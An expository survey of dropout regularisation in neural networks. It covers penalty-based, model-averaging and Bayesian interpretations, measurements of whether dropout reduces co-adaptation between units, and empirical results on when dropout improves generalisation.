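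The approximation worked well when classifying posts from two newsgroups, one on atheism and one on Christianity, using 22,000 features. It became slightly less accurate late in training, when predictions were very confident. Because the penalty does not depend on labels, Wager and colleagues could also estimate it from unlabelled documents. Using these documents consistently improved on ordinary dropout in their text classification tests.

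### Low rank in two-layer linear networks

A network with one hidden layer and no activation function can only compute a linear map, but it has hidden units to mask. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied this case. If unit $i$ has incoming weights $v_i$ and outgoing weights $u_i$, and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the expected loss with dropout is

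$$\text{ordinary loss} + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\lVert u_i\rVert^2\,\lVert v_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $r$ is the number of hidden units. This follows from the linear regression formula, because $\lVert v_i\rVert^2$ is the average squared activation of unit $i$.

Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither term. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) proves that in deeper networks, scaling one layer up and another down to compensate also leaves both the function and the dropout objective the same. The L2 penalty does change under this kind of rescaling. For example, a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, computes the same function as a chain of 20 and 0.3, but the sum of squares rises from 13 to about 400.

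Mianjy and colleagues proved that at any global minimum, the product $\lVert u_i\rVert\lVert v_i\rVert$ is the same for every hidden unit. No unit matters more than another. They also found the linear map that the trained network computes. Any linear map has a set of singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero ones. Dropout subtracts the same amount from each singular value of the target map and sets to zero any that would become negative. If $\rho$ values survive and their average in the target is $\kappa$, the amount is

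$$\frac{\lambda\rho\kappa}{r+\lambda\rho}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the target has singular values 4 and 1, the network has two hidden units and the dropout rate is 0.5. Keeping both values would mean subtracting 1.25 from each, which is more than the smaller value itself. The network therefore keeps only the larger value, reduced by 4/3 to about 2.67. With 20 hidden units, the amount subtracted from each falls to about 0.23, and the network keeps both. This fits the advice to widen a layer when adding dropout.

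The two-unit case also shows that equally important units can be scaled copies of each other. The trained map has rank 1, and the minimum requires both units to respond to the same direction. Srivastava and colleagues considered this solution unlikely. Even with low rank, there are no idle units to delete, because all the units are equally important, but duplicates could be merged.

In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, gradient descent with dropout reached the predicted minimum. The hidden units became equally important during training, and this happened faster at higher dropout rates.

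### Deep networks: a changed loss and noisy updates

No exact formula is available for deep networks with curved activation functions. Dropout also changes more than the expected loss, because each update uses one random mask and its gradient therefore differs from the gradient of the expected loss. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) distinguishes an explicit effect, which is the change in the expected loss that the preceding formulas describe, from an implicit effect, which comes from random variation in the updates. This variation can lead training to a different solution even if the expected loss stays the same.

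To separate the effects of the expected loss and the variance due to masks, Wei and colleagues ran each training example through $k$ masks and averaged the losses before updating the weights. Ordinary dropout has $k=1$. A larger $k$ leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance by $k$. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on two collections of English text, Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million). Results on held-out text became clearly worse as $k$ grew, so the benefit of dropout did not come from the expected loss alone. Even at $k=32$, however, the models overfitted less than a model without dropout.

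Wei and colleagues then put the noise back by computing the gradient under two fresh masks and adding the scaled difference to the update for $k=4$. The difference averages zero, so it cannot change the expected loss. Adding it restored the performance of ordinary dropout, which is good evidence that the noise itself was responsible.

They also derived a formula for the explicit effect that extends the one for logistic regression. For each layer, with activations $h_j$,

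$$R \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j h_j^2\,\big(J^\top H J\big)_{jj},$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's activations, and $H$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In a linear regression, $J$ holds the weights and $H$ is 2, which gives the exact penalty again. In a deep network, the penalty is large when small changes in strong activations would alter predictions about which the model is unsure. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) describes a similar penalty for two-layer networks, which couples the size of each unit's weights with the size of its responses to the training data.

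The table compares these replacements with dropout, using perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training method | Penn Treebank, LSTM | WikiText-103, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | About 120 | 29.45 |
| Tuned L2 | 112.04 | – |
| Explicit penalty only | 84.52 | 24.12 |
| Explicit penalty and added noise | 72.99 | – |
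| Dropout | 73.76 | 23.39 |

On Penn Treebank, the penalty and the noise together matched dropout, so the two formulas account for most of dropout's effect there. Training with them took about three times as long, so they are more useful for analysis than as a practical substitute. The weighting by $H$ was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed it and treated all outputs alike, the best perplexity was 108.76, little better than with L2.

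The implicit effect depended on the amount of data. A transformer trained on all of WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens, reached a perplexity of 23.39 with one mask per example, 23.13 with two and 23.14 with four, so reducing the noise did no harm. On a fifth of the data, the perplexities were 46.05, 46.07 and 47.40, so four masks did worse than one. On the full dataset, the penalty alone achieved 88% of dropout's improvement.

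### Very wide networks

*Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies dropout as the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. The network's output is the average of the contributions of $n$ hidden units, which is what "mean-field" refers to. The phase diagram shows which effects of dropout remain in the infinite-width limit, depending on how the learning rate and the keep probability change with the width.

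Dropout has three effects on training. Masking units in the forward pass adds noise to the prediction. Masking them in the backward pass limits each step to a random subset of units, with larger steps for the units it does update. Using the same mask in both passes adds a regularisation penalty to the training objective.

| Keep probability as width grows | Learning rate as width grows | Effects that survive |
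|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Random updates |
| Shrinks more slowly than 1/width | Shrinks in proportion to the keep probability | Random updates |
| Fixed, or shrinks more slowly than 1/width | Shrinks faster than the keep probability | None |
| Shrinks like 1/width | Shrinks faster than 1/width | Penalty |
| Shrinks like 1/width | Shrinks like 1/width | All three (conjectured) |

The penalty that most earlier theory studied remains only when the learning rate is of order 1/width or smaller, which Chizat and colleagues consider impractically slow. The earlier example with identical inputs suggests why the penalty disappears at a fixed dropout rate. When many units contribute to an output, removing a random half of them and doubling the rest hardly changes their average.

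With a fixed learning rate and keep probability, dropout in the limit is equivalent to computing the gradient for the complete network and then updating a random subset of units. Chizat and colleagues suggest that this may help because units can take larger steps than would be stable if they all moved at once.

The three effects were tested on two classes of MNIST digits, using a network with 4,000 hidden units. Masking only the backward pass did almost as well as dropout and fully accounted for its faster progress early in training. Adding independent masks in the forward pass did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. The proofs cover only two-layer networks with squared loss and bounded, smooth units, so they do not directly apply to a transformer.

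### Dropout as model averaging

In their 2012 paper, Hinton and colleagues also interpreted dropout as averaging over $2^N$ sub-networks that share weights, one for each possible mask of the $N$ hidden units. They compared this to bagging, which trains separate models on random selections of the data and averages their predictions. They called dropout an extreme form of bagging in which each model is trained on a single training case and sharing weights strongly regularises the models.

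Running $2^N$ networks at test time is impossible, so the unmasked network has to stand in for them. For one hidden layer with a softmax output, it does so exactly. Under mask $m$, the log-probability of class $c$ is

$$\log \pi_c^{(m)} = z_c^{(m)} - \log\sum_k e^{z_k^{(m)}}, \qquad z_c^{(m)} = \sum_j w_{cj}\,\frac{m_j}{1-p}\,h_j + b_c .$$

The activations $h_j$ do not depend on the mask, so the average of $z_c^{(m)}$ over masks is the score $z_c$ of the unmasked network. The other term is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so the unmasked network's output is the rescaled geometric mean of the sub-networks' predictions.

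A network with one hidden unit has only two sub-networks. Suppose the dropout rate is 0.5, and the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 when the unit is present and 0.5 when it is absent. The odds are then 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is 3 to 1, so the unmasked network gives the correct class a probability of 0.75. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would give 0.7.

The two sub-networks have an average loss of 0.40, while the unmasked network has a loss of 0.29. Hinton and colleagues note that the unmasked network always does better than this average unless all the sub-networks agree. The difference of 0.11 is the dropout penalty, and the approximate formula for logistic regression gives the same value to two decimal places. Model averaging and the penalty therefore describe the same equation, in which the average loss of the sub-networks equals the loss of the unmasked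 network plus the penalty.

The result is no longer exact when another layer with a nonlinear activation function follows the masked one, as in the earlier ReLU example. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters by training small networks with two hidden layers of 10 units and computing the predictions under all 2<sup>20</sup> masks. On seven classification tasks, with 50 networks each, the unmasked network's error did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean also made little difference, changing test error by at most 0.75 percentage points.

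Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with its own weights and one permanent mask. Their averaged predictions had an error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. This suggests that sharing weights matters as well as averaging, although 360 networks are far fewer than the $2^N$ possible masks, and the training settings had been tuned for dropout.

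### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian methods replace a single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, which narrows as data accumulate. Calculating the posterior exactly is usually infeasible for neural networks. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argue that training with dropout and L2 regularisation fits an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. They propose Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps random masking on at test time and runs each input through the network several times. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is used as a measure of uncertainty.

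The main criticism is that the spread does not narrow with more data. With two identical inputs and weights of (1/3, 1/3), the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.47. Repeating the training example a million times multiplies the error and the penalty by the same factor, so the best weights and the spread stay the same. Verdoja and Kyrki trained models with 500 weights on numbers with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. At a dropout rate of 0.5, their formula predicts an output variance of 0.199 in both cases, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249. Users therefore have to tune the dropout rate until the spread matches the real uncertainty.

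Other tests support the same conclusion. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, used a model with ten weights, whose exact posterior they could calculate. None of its 1,024 masked versions matched the true model, so the dropout approximation assigned the true model zero probability. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, left a gap in the training data. Predictions from two standard Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap, but the spread of dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant.

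Maeda gives dropout a Bayesian interpretation in which the unknowns are the masks rather than the weights. In this view, ordinary dropout fixes the probability of each mask in advance, and learning the dropout rate from the data would give a better approximation.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

The penalty and model-averaging accounts of dropout share an objective, so under both, training has to lower the average loss of the sub-networks. If dropout works by making updates noisy, random masks could help even if training aimed only to lower the loss of the unmasked network.

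Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this with a method they called dropout boosting, which draws the same masks as dropout but updates each sub-network to improve the combined prediction of all the sub-networks rather than its own. This keeps the noise and removes the penalty. Across 50 matched settings on MNIST, dropout boosting did no better on average than training without dropout, while ordinary dropout consistently helped.

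Chizat and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they applied masks only in the backward pass. In a network with one hidden layer, their procedure differs from dropout boosting only in step size, because both compute the error from the unmasked network and then update only the units that the mask keeps. But the 2013 networks had two hidden layers and classified all ten digits, whereas the 2025 network had one very wide hidden layer and classified only two. The benefit of random updates may therefore depend on the width or the task, but these results are not enough to tell which.

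The language models of Wei and colleagues fit neither extreme. On the full WikiText-103, averaging over four masks removed none of dropout's benefit, though it should have removed much of it if the benefit came mainly from random updates. The same averaging hurt performance on the much smaller Penn Treebank. Their results link the value of noise to the amount of data, while the phase diagram links it to width and learning rate. An experiment that varied width and data together could test both claims.

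The accounts also differ on hidden units. The 2012 hypothesis predicts units that are useful on their own and learn different features, while the linear analysis allows dropout to produce duplicate units. Both are compatible with a lower test error, so telling them apart requires measuring the units themselves.

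## Testing whether dropout reduces co-adaptation

A test of whether dropout reduces co-adaptation has to compare how much units depend on each other in networks trained with and without dropout. Researchers have measured this dependence in several ways. A lower test error cannot show that dropout reduces it, because other regularisers lower test error too.

### What would count as a measurement

The simplest measure of co-adaptation is correlation, or how closely two units' activations rise and fall together across inputs. Knockout tests measure how much the loss rises when an experimenter switches off one component of a trained network. Two other measures, redundancy and synergy, come from information theory. Information about the right answer is redundant if it is available from either of two units alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Some researchers also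 look at how localised a stored fact is, meaning how small a part of the network they have to change to alter it.

Synergy is closest to the definition of co-adaptation. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured it with a method called partial information decomposition. For two units with activations $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a right answer $Y$,

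$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,$$

where $I$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, $R$ is the redundant information, $S$ the synergistic information, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ the information unique to each unit. If each unit holds an independent random bit and the answer is whether the bits match, neither unit alone gives any information and $S$ is 1 bit. The correlation between these two units is zero, although each is useless without the other.

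The three equations have four unknowns. They determine the difference $S - R$, but finding $S$ and $R$ separately also requires a definition of redundancy.

The earlier 7-detector example shows how the measures differ. Unit A responds to the top stroke in 7s and 5s, and unit B cancels A's contribution on the smudged 5s. We assume that all ten digits are equally common and that no other digit activates either unit. The table compares this pair with two identical detectors that each supply half the output on 7s, and with one good detector paired with an unrelated unit that does not affect the output. Losses are mean squared errors over all digits.

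| | A and B | Two identical detectors | One detector, one unrelated unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Knockout cost of each unit | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Cost of removing both, minus the two separate costs | −0.2 | +0.05 | 0 |
| $S - R$, in bits | 0.18 | −0.47 | 0 |

Correlation is highest between the identical detectors, even though neither depends on the other. Knocking out a unit measures how important it is, but not whether it depends on other units. Removing B worsens performance by 0.1, the same amount as removing the detector that works alone.

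Removing two units together gives a better test. If $L$ is the loss of the complete network and the subscripts show what is missing, the third row of the table is

$$L_{-AB} - L_{-A} - L_{-B} + L .$$

A negative value means that each unit is more harmful, or less useful, when the other is removed, as with A and B. A positive value means that each unit partly compensates for the loss of the other. The calculation is simple, but a layer of 800 units has 319,600 pairs, so in practice an experimenter would test a random sample.

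Measuring neurons in pairs may also miss co-adaptation within larger groups. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) points out that pairwise information measures cannot separate redundant from synergistic contributions among several neurons, so they count some information twice or miss it. Hinton and colleagues were concerned with these larger groups, since they wrote of features that help only alongside "several other specific feature detectors".

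### The feature images from 2012

The first evidence on whether dropout reduces co-adaptation came from pictures of a network's learned features, which looked like pen strokes only when the network was trained with dropout. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 units, once with dropout and once without. For each version, they displayed the incoming weights of 100 randomly chosen first-layer units, with one picture per unit.

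The pictures are weak evidence because they show only what makes a unit respond. Co-adaptation depends on how later layers combine the responses, and a picture of the incoming weights doesn't show that. In the example above, a picture of unit A would show a clean horizontal stroke, even though A gives the wrong answer on every 5 unless B corrects it.

The comparison also had no numerical measure of dependence and no other regulariser as a control. When Hinton and colleagues trained with dropout on MNIST, they also capped each unit's incoming weights, which could itself change how the features look.

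### Correlated noise in a model that can be solved

Mori and Mignacco replaced pictures with a quantity they could calculate. In their model, a fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, with some random error added to each label, and a "student" network learns from these labels. In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. The weight vector of each student unit then splits into a part along the teacher's weights $w^*$ and a remainder:

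$$w_i = R_i\,w^* + \tilde{w}_i, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \frac{\tilde{w}_1\cdot\tilde{w}_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert} .$$

The remainder $\tilde{w}_i$ is what the unit has learned from noise. The quantity $\tilde\Delta$ measures how much the two units have learned from the same noise. When the network adds the units' outputs, independent errors partly cancel, while identical errors add up.

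With label noise of standard deviation 0.3, a dropout rate of 0.32 made $\tilde\Delta$ much smaller throughout training. It also made each unit's weights align less closely with the teacher's, because each unit received fewer updates. The gain from independent errors outweighed the weaker alignment, so the test error fell substantially.

In the equations for the start of training, dropout makes the noise in two units' weights less correlated because the units are not always updated together. Let $q = 1-p$ be the keep probability. Each unit is updated in a fraction $q$ of the steps, so the noise in its weights grows in proportion to $q$. The two units receive the same update only when both are present, so the noise they share grows in proportion to $q^2$. The correlation between their noisy parts is therefore about $q$, which is 1 without dropout and 0.68 at a dropout rate of 0.32.

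For this pair of units, with a learning rate of 1, the early change in test error is proportional to

$$a\,(q^3 + q^4) - q^2, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{3} + \sigma^2 ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The $q^3$ term comes from each unit's own noise, the $q^4$ term from shared noise and the $q^2$ term from the signal. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best keep probability, $q = 4/(3a + \sqrt{9a^2 + 32a})$.

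| Variance of label noise | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best dropout rate early in training | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Mori and Mignacco found the same rise with label noise at later stages of training. In their follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, the best schedules start without dropout while the units are still aligning quickly with the teacher, then raise the rate gradually. Dropout should begin sooner when the labels are noisier.

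These results support the idea that dropout makes units more independent, but they differ from the 2012 account, in which one unit corrects another. In this model, both units share noise because they learned from the same examples and so make the same mistake.

Second, a lower learning rate can have the same effect as dropout. When Mori and Mignacco chose the learning rate and the dropout rate together for the start of training, the best dropout rate was zero. At very low learning rates, the units pick up almost no noise, and the best dropout rate for the middle stage of training stays below 1/12.

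Third, dropout can stop units from learning different things, the opposite of what Srivastava and colleagues had expected. When the teacher and student have the same number of hidden units, training without dropout eventually leads each student unit to match a different teacher unit. Above a critical dropout rate, this never happens, and every student unit stays equally aligned with all the teacher units.

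The model also assumes a new example at every step, so it does not cover repeated training on the same data, which is the situation dropout was designed for. Mori and Mignacco leave that case to future work.

### Covariance between units on MNIST

In *Continuous Dropout*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary dropout with continuous versions, which multiply each activation by a random number between 0 and 1. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST and calculated the covariance (correlation before scaling) of every pair of units in a layer. For each of ten images, they repeated the random masking 10,000 times. The covariances were closer to zero with the continuous masks than with ordinary dropout, and Shen and colleagues concluded that continuous masks prevent co-adaptation better.

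However, this procedure holds the image fixed and varies the mask, so it measures how the masks shake two units together. Their own formula for a linear layer shows the problem. The covariance between units $i$ and $l$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(m)\sum_j w_{ij}\,w_{lj}\,x_j^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ is the variance of the mask. This variance is 1/4 for ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5 and 1/12 for a mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The uniform mask would cut the covariance to a third even if the weights were identical. A fairer test would switch all masks off and measure how the units vary together across different images.

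### Switching off experts in a language model

Knockout cost has the advantage of being measurable in large models. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in mixture-of-experts language models, which replace each feed-forward sub-layer with many smaller networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. The models in their dropout comparison had 64 experts per layer, with four active for each token, and used about 200 million of their 931 million parameters per token.

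After training, Jha and colleagues set all the weights of one expert to zero and left the router and the other experts unchanged. They measured the rise in loss on 16,384 tokens of held-out web text, with dropout off. They repeated this for every expert in every layer and took the median rise.

Models trained with dropout had a lower median knockout cost, whether they had seen their training data once or many times. Repeating the data raised the knockout cost. In models with 80 million active parameters, repeating the data 32 times multiplied it by 1.1 with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 with 128. Since dropout also reduced overfitting to repeated data, Jha and colleagues suggest that it works by removing dependence on any single expert and encouraging several, more varied representations of the same features.

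This is direct evidence that the models rely less on individual parts, but it is less clear that it shows reduced co-adaptation. An expert contains many hidden units, and if removing it does a lot of damage, that may mean only that the expert is useful on its own. Jha and colleagues describe this damage as a measure of specialisation, which is a different property. Dropout also trains a network to cope with missing signals, so we would expect removing a signal afterwards to do less damage.

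In the same study, Jha and colleagues counted how often each pair of experts in a layer processed the same token, then calculated how evenly those counts were spread across the pairs. Dropout made the counts more even, which fits the idea that each expert has to work in combination with many others. But repeating the data also made the counts more even while making overfitting worse, so varied pairings are not enough to prevent overfitting.

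Removing pairs of experts would be a more direct test. If dropout mainly creates backups, removing two experts that back each other up should hurt performance more than the two separate removals combined. If dropout mainly stops experts from correcting each other's mistakes, there should be fewer pairs for which removing both hurts performance less than the separate removals combined.

### Editing stored facts

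Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout reduces co-adaptation by pretraining BERT models with and without dropout, then trying to replace the facts the models had stored. They reasoned that if dropout forces a network to build several independent routes to the same answer, a fact should be spread over more places and be harder to change.

They represented each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a country, "capital" and a city. They shuffled the objects within each relation, edited the model to produce the new object, and tested it on phrasings of the fact that the edit had not used. Two methods made the edits:

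- MEND trains a small additional network that turns an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a change to the model's weights. Its training rewards the new answer and penalises changes to unrelated facts.
- ReFT leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal vectors during the calculation. Liu and colleagues used it in four layers, on the first and last tokens of each sequence, and restricted each change to four directions.

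After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the models trained without dropout. The difference was small but statistically clear across five random seeds. ReFT showed no significant difference.

They suggest that dropout limits co-adaptation among input features, so the model stores several independent copies of a fact. An edit to the weights has to change every copy, while ReFT may be less sensitive to where the copies are because it works in separate directions of the internal vectors. They did not count or locate the copies to test this. They avoided the usual methods for finding where a model stores a fact because recent work had found them unreliable.

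The models without dropout were also better language models. This could also explain the editing results, since a better model may give MEND a more useful gradient whether or not its facts are localised. Comparing models with equal pretraining loss would help to separate the two explanations. Even then, editing success would measure co-adaptation only indirectly, since one copy of a fact may rely on many units or on few.

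### Measuring redundancy directly

Proca and colleagues measured redundancy and synergy in networks with two hidden layers of ten units, which were small enough for the calculation. Each network learned to output either the first of two input bits (COPY) or whether the two bits differ (XOR), which requires combining them. The researchers trained networks at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and averaged the measures over all pairs of units in a layer.

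Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. On COPY, it also reduced the information the network kept about the second bit, which the task does not need. The networks therefore seem to have discarded irrelevant information and stored relevant information several times. Srivastava and colleagues had thought such copying unlikely, but it occurred here even in layers of only ten units.

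Proca and colleagues then ranked the units by their average synergy with the others in the layer and switched them off one at a time, starting from either end of the ranking. Removing the most synergistic units hurt performance the most. With dropout, the COPY networks kept working until more than half their units were gone. Dropout also let the XOR networks lose more of their least synergistic units, but their performance still fell quickly when the most synergistic ones were removed.

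Some tasks, such as XOR, require a network to combine pieces of information that are useless separately. The XOR result matters for the original explanation because dropout left that dependence in place and made the networks store more backup information around it. It is not known whether the same holds in a large network with spare capacity, because exact calculations of this kind become impractical as the number of units grows.

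### Whether less dependence is what helps

Even if dropout makes units less dependent on each other, this may not be why it improves generalisation. Random masks add noise to training, and the noise could cause both effects separately. To find out whether reducing the dependence improves generalisation, an experimenter has to change the dependence directly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, came closest to doing so. They measured the interaction between units $i$ and $j$ by switching them on and off while a random set $S$ of other units stayed on:

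$$\Delta f(S,i,j) = f(S\cup\{i,j\}) - f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S\cup\{j\}) + f(S),$$

where $f$ is the network's score for the correct class. They averaged this over many sets $S$ and took the absolute value as the strength of the interaction. In four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.5 made interactions weaker.

They also linked strong interactions to overfitting. They gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels and trained networks to fit nearly all of them. Interactions between regions of an image were stronger for the mislabelled images than for the rest, by about 68% on MNIST, 12% on Tiny ImageNet and 81% on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

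Next, they trained networks without dropout but with a penalty applied directly to the interactions. The table shows accuracy on two sets of small photographs. They used only 10% of the training data so that overfitting would be severe.

| Accuracy (%) | No regulariser | Dropout at 0.5 | Best interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
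| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 33.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 37.6 | 32.6 | 45.2 |

The penalty improved every network in the table, which suggests that reducing interactions can itself improve generalisation. The comparison is not quite fair to dropout, because the last column shows the best test-image result from five penalty strengths, while dropout was tested at only one rate. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 64.3% when the strength was doubled from its best value.

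Dropout lowered the accuracy of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, even though Zhang and colleagues had found that it weakens interactions in that setting. Weaker interactions therefore do not guarantee higher accuracy.

Their measure also misses the simplest kind of co-adaptation. For units A and B on a smudged 5, the interaction is $0 - 1 - (-1) + 0 = 0$, because the two contributions simply add up and the measure detects only combinations that are not additive. With squared error in place of the output, the same formula gives −2. Taking the absolute value also makes units that back each other up count the same as units that correct each other.

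There are some theoretical reasons to doubt that dropout prevents units from correcting each other. In linear regression, it penalises large weights and not mutual correction as such. Shen and colleagues show that for a single logistic unit, the approximate penalty for ordinary dropout contains no products of different weights, and they conclude that ordinary dropout does little against co-adaptation within a layer. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* gives a case in which the right output is the sum of the inputs, so a network needs no negative weights, yet training with dropout produces some. In that paper, Helmbold and Long present this as a counterpoint to the idea that dropout discourages co-adaptation.

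### Networks that compensate without dropout

Language models can also compensate for missing parts without being trained to. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues switched off single attention layers in a language model trained without dropout. A later layer often changed its behaviour to partly compensate for the missing one, which they call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found similar effects in several families of models when they removed individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

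A network can therefore be robust to a missing component without dropout. A researcher who finds backup components in a model trained with dropout needs to compare it with a matched model trained without dropout before attributing them to dropout. Jha and colleagues and Proca and colleagues both had such controls, so self-repair does not undermine their comparisons.

If later layers compensate when a component is knocked out, the rise in loss understates what that component normally contributes. A smaller rise could then mean either that the component contributed less in the first place or that the rest of the network was better at replacing it.

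### How far the original explanation stands

The best-supported part of the 2012 explanation is that dropout makes a network rely less on any one component. The expert knockouts show this in language models, and the redundancy measurements show it in very small networks. In both cases, the network probably does this by storing the same information in several places.

There is weaker evidence that dropout breaks up groups of units that correct each other's mistakes. No study described here measured such groups in a large network, and calculations for simple models give conflicting results. There is also little evidence that dropout makes units learn more varied features, since it increased redundancy in one set of experiments and prevented specialisation in the solvable model.

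Whether dropout improves results on new data by reducing dependence between units also remains unproved. The interaction penalty shows only that such a mechanism could work. A good test would train one network with dropout and another with a different regulariser until both reached the same held-out loss, and then remove random pairs of units from each. If the dropout network had fewer pairs that depended on each other, the effect would be specific to dropout and not just a sign of less overfitting.

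With dropout, VGG-11 had weaker interactions but classified fewer images correctly. Measuring co-adaptation is therefore a poor substitute for measuring held-out loss when deciding whether to use dropout.

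## Deciding whether dropout will improve a model

The best guide to whether dropout will help a model is how many times the model sees each example during training. A large network trained on a small dataset for hundreds of passes can memorise it, and dropout makes that harder. A language model that reads each document once has little chance to memorise anything, so dropout mostly slows its learning. Published results that seem to contradict each other often come from models that saw their training data a different number of times.

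### Small labelled datasets

Hinton and colleagues tested dropout on five labelled datasets in 2012, and the error fell on all of them.

| Dataset | Measure | Without dropout | With dropout | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Errors on 10,000 images | 160 | About 130 | 19% |
| MNIST, dropout on the pixels too | Errors on 10,000 images | 160 | About 110 | 31% |
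| TIMIT, recorded speech | Error in recognising speech sounds | 22.7% | 19.7% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Classification error | 16.6% | 15.6% | 6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Classification error | 48.6% | 42.4% | 13% |
| Reuters, news articles | Classification error | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |

Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. The 160 errors on MNIST came from the best comparable published network, so the difference also reflects the weight cap, the learning-rate schedule and the 3,000 epochs of training. For TIMIT, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Hinton and colleagues picked the architecture that did best with dropout on validation data, then tested that architecture with and without it. This favours dropout, because someone choosing an architecture for training without dropout would probably pick a smaller one, which would overfit less and be harder to beat.

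In the speech results, dropout helped less when the baseline was better. Srivastava and colleagues report that it cut the error rate of a pretrained four-layer network from 22.7% to 19.7%, a gain of 3 percentage points. A pretrained eight-layer network already reached about 20.5% without dropout. Dropout brought it to 19.7% too, a gain of less than 1 point.

Other experiments from the same period compared the same networks with and without dropout. Srivastava and colleagues trained six architectures both ways on MNIST, with two to four hidden layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, and kept all other settings fixed. Every network trained with dropout had a lower test error than any trained without it. Hinton and colleagues also fine-tuned five pretrained networks both ways. The five made between 88 and 103 errors on MNIST without dropout, and between 77 and 83 with it.

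Dropout reduced error on CIFAR-10 more when it was applied to more of the network. The 2012 figure comes from using dropout only in the last hidden layer. In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues applied it to every layer of a convolutional network and got an error of 12.61%, compared with 14.98% for the best similar network without dropout, which was tuned by automatic search. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, the error fell from 43.48% to 37.20%.

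Dropout produced its smallest relative gain on the Reuters dataset. The difference of 1.43 percentage points is about 2,900 of the 201,369 test articles, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still modest. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the dataset was large enough to limit overfitting.

### How the gain depends on the amount of data

To test how dropout performs with different amounts of training data, Srivastava and colleagues trained the same architecture on random subsets of MNIST containing 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. The network had about 4 million weights and used dropout rates of 0.5 in the hidden layers and 0.2 on the input pixels.

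With 100 or 500 training images, dropout did not help, because the network had at least 8,000 weights per image and could memorise the images despite the noise from dropout. As the training set grew, the gain from dropout rose to a peak, then declined because there was less overfitting to prevent. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that each combination of architecture and dropout rate has a "sweet spot" in the amount of data.

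In *Regularization Effect of Dropout*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zhao (2021) repeated the experiment with ten runs at each size and found the same pattern. Zhao then tested dropout on the task of telling apart two overlapping clouds of artificial data points. In two dimensions, dropout stopped helping once there were 500 training examples, but in ten dimensions it continued to help with far more data. There is therefore no fixed number of examples at which dropout stops helping.

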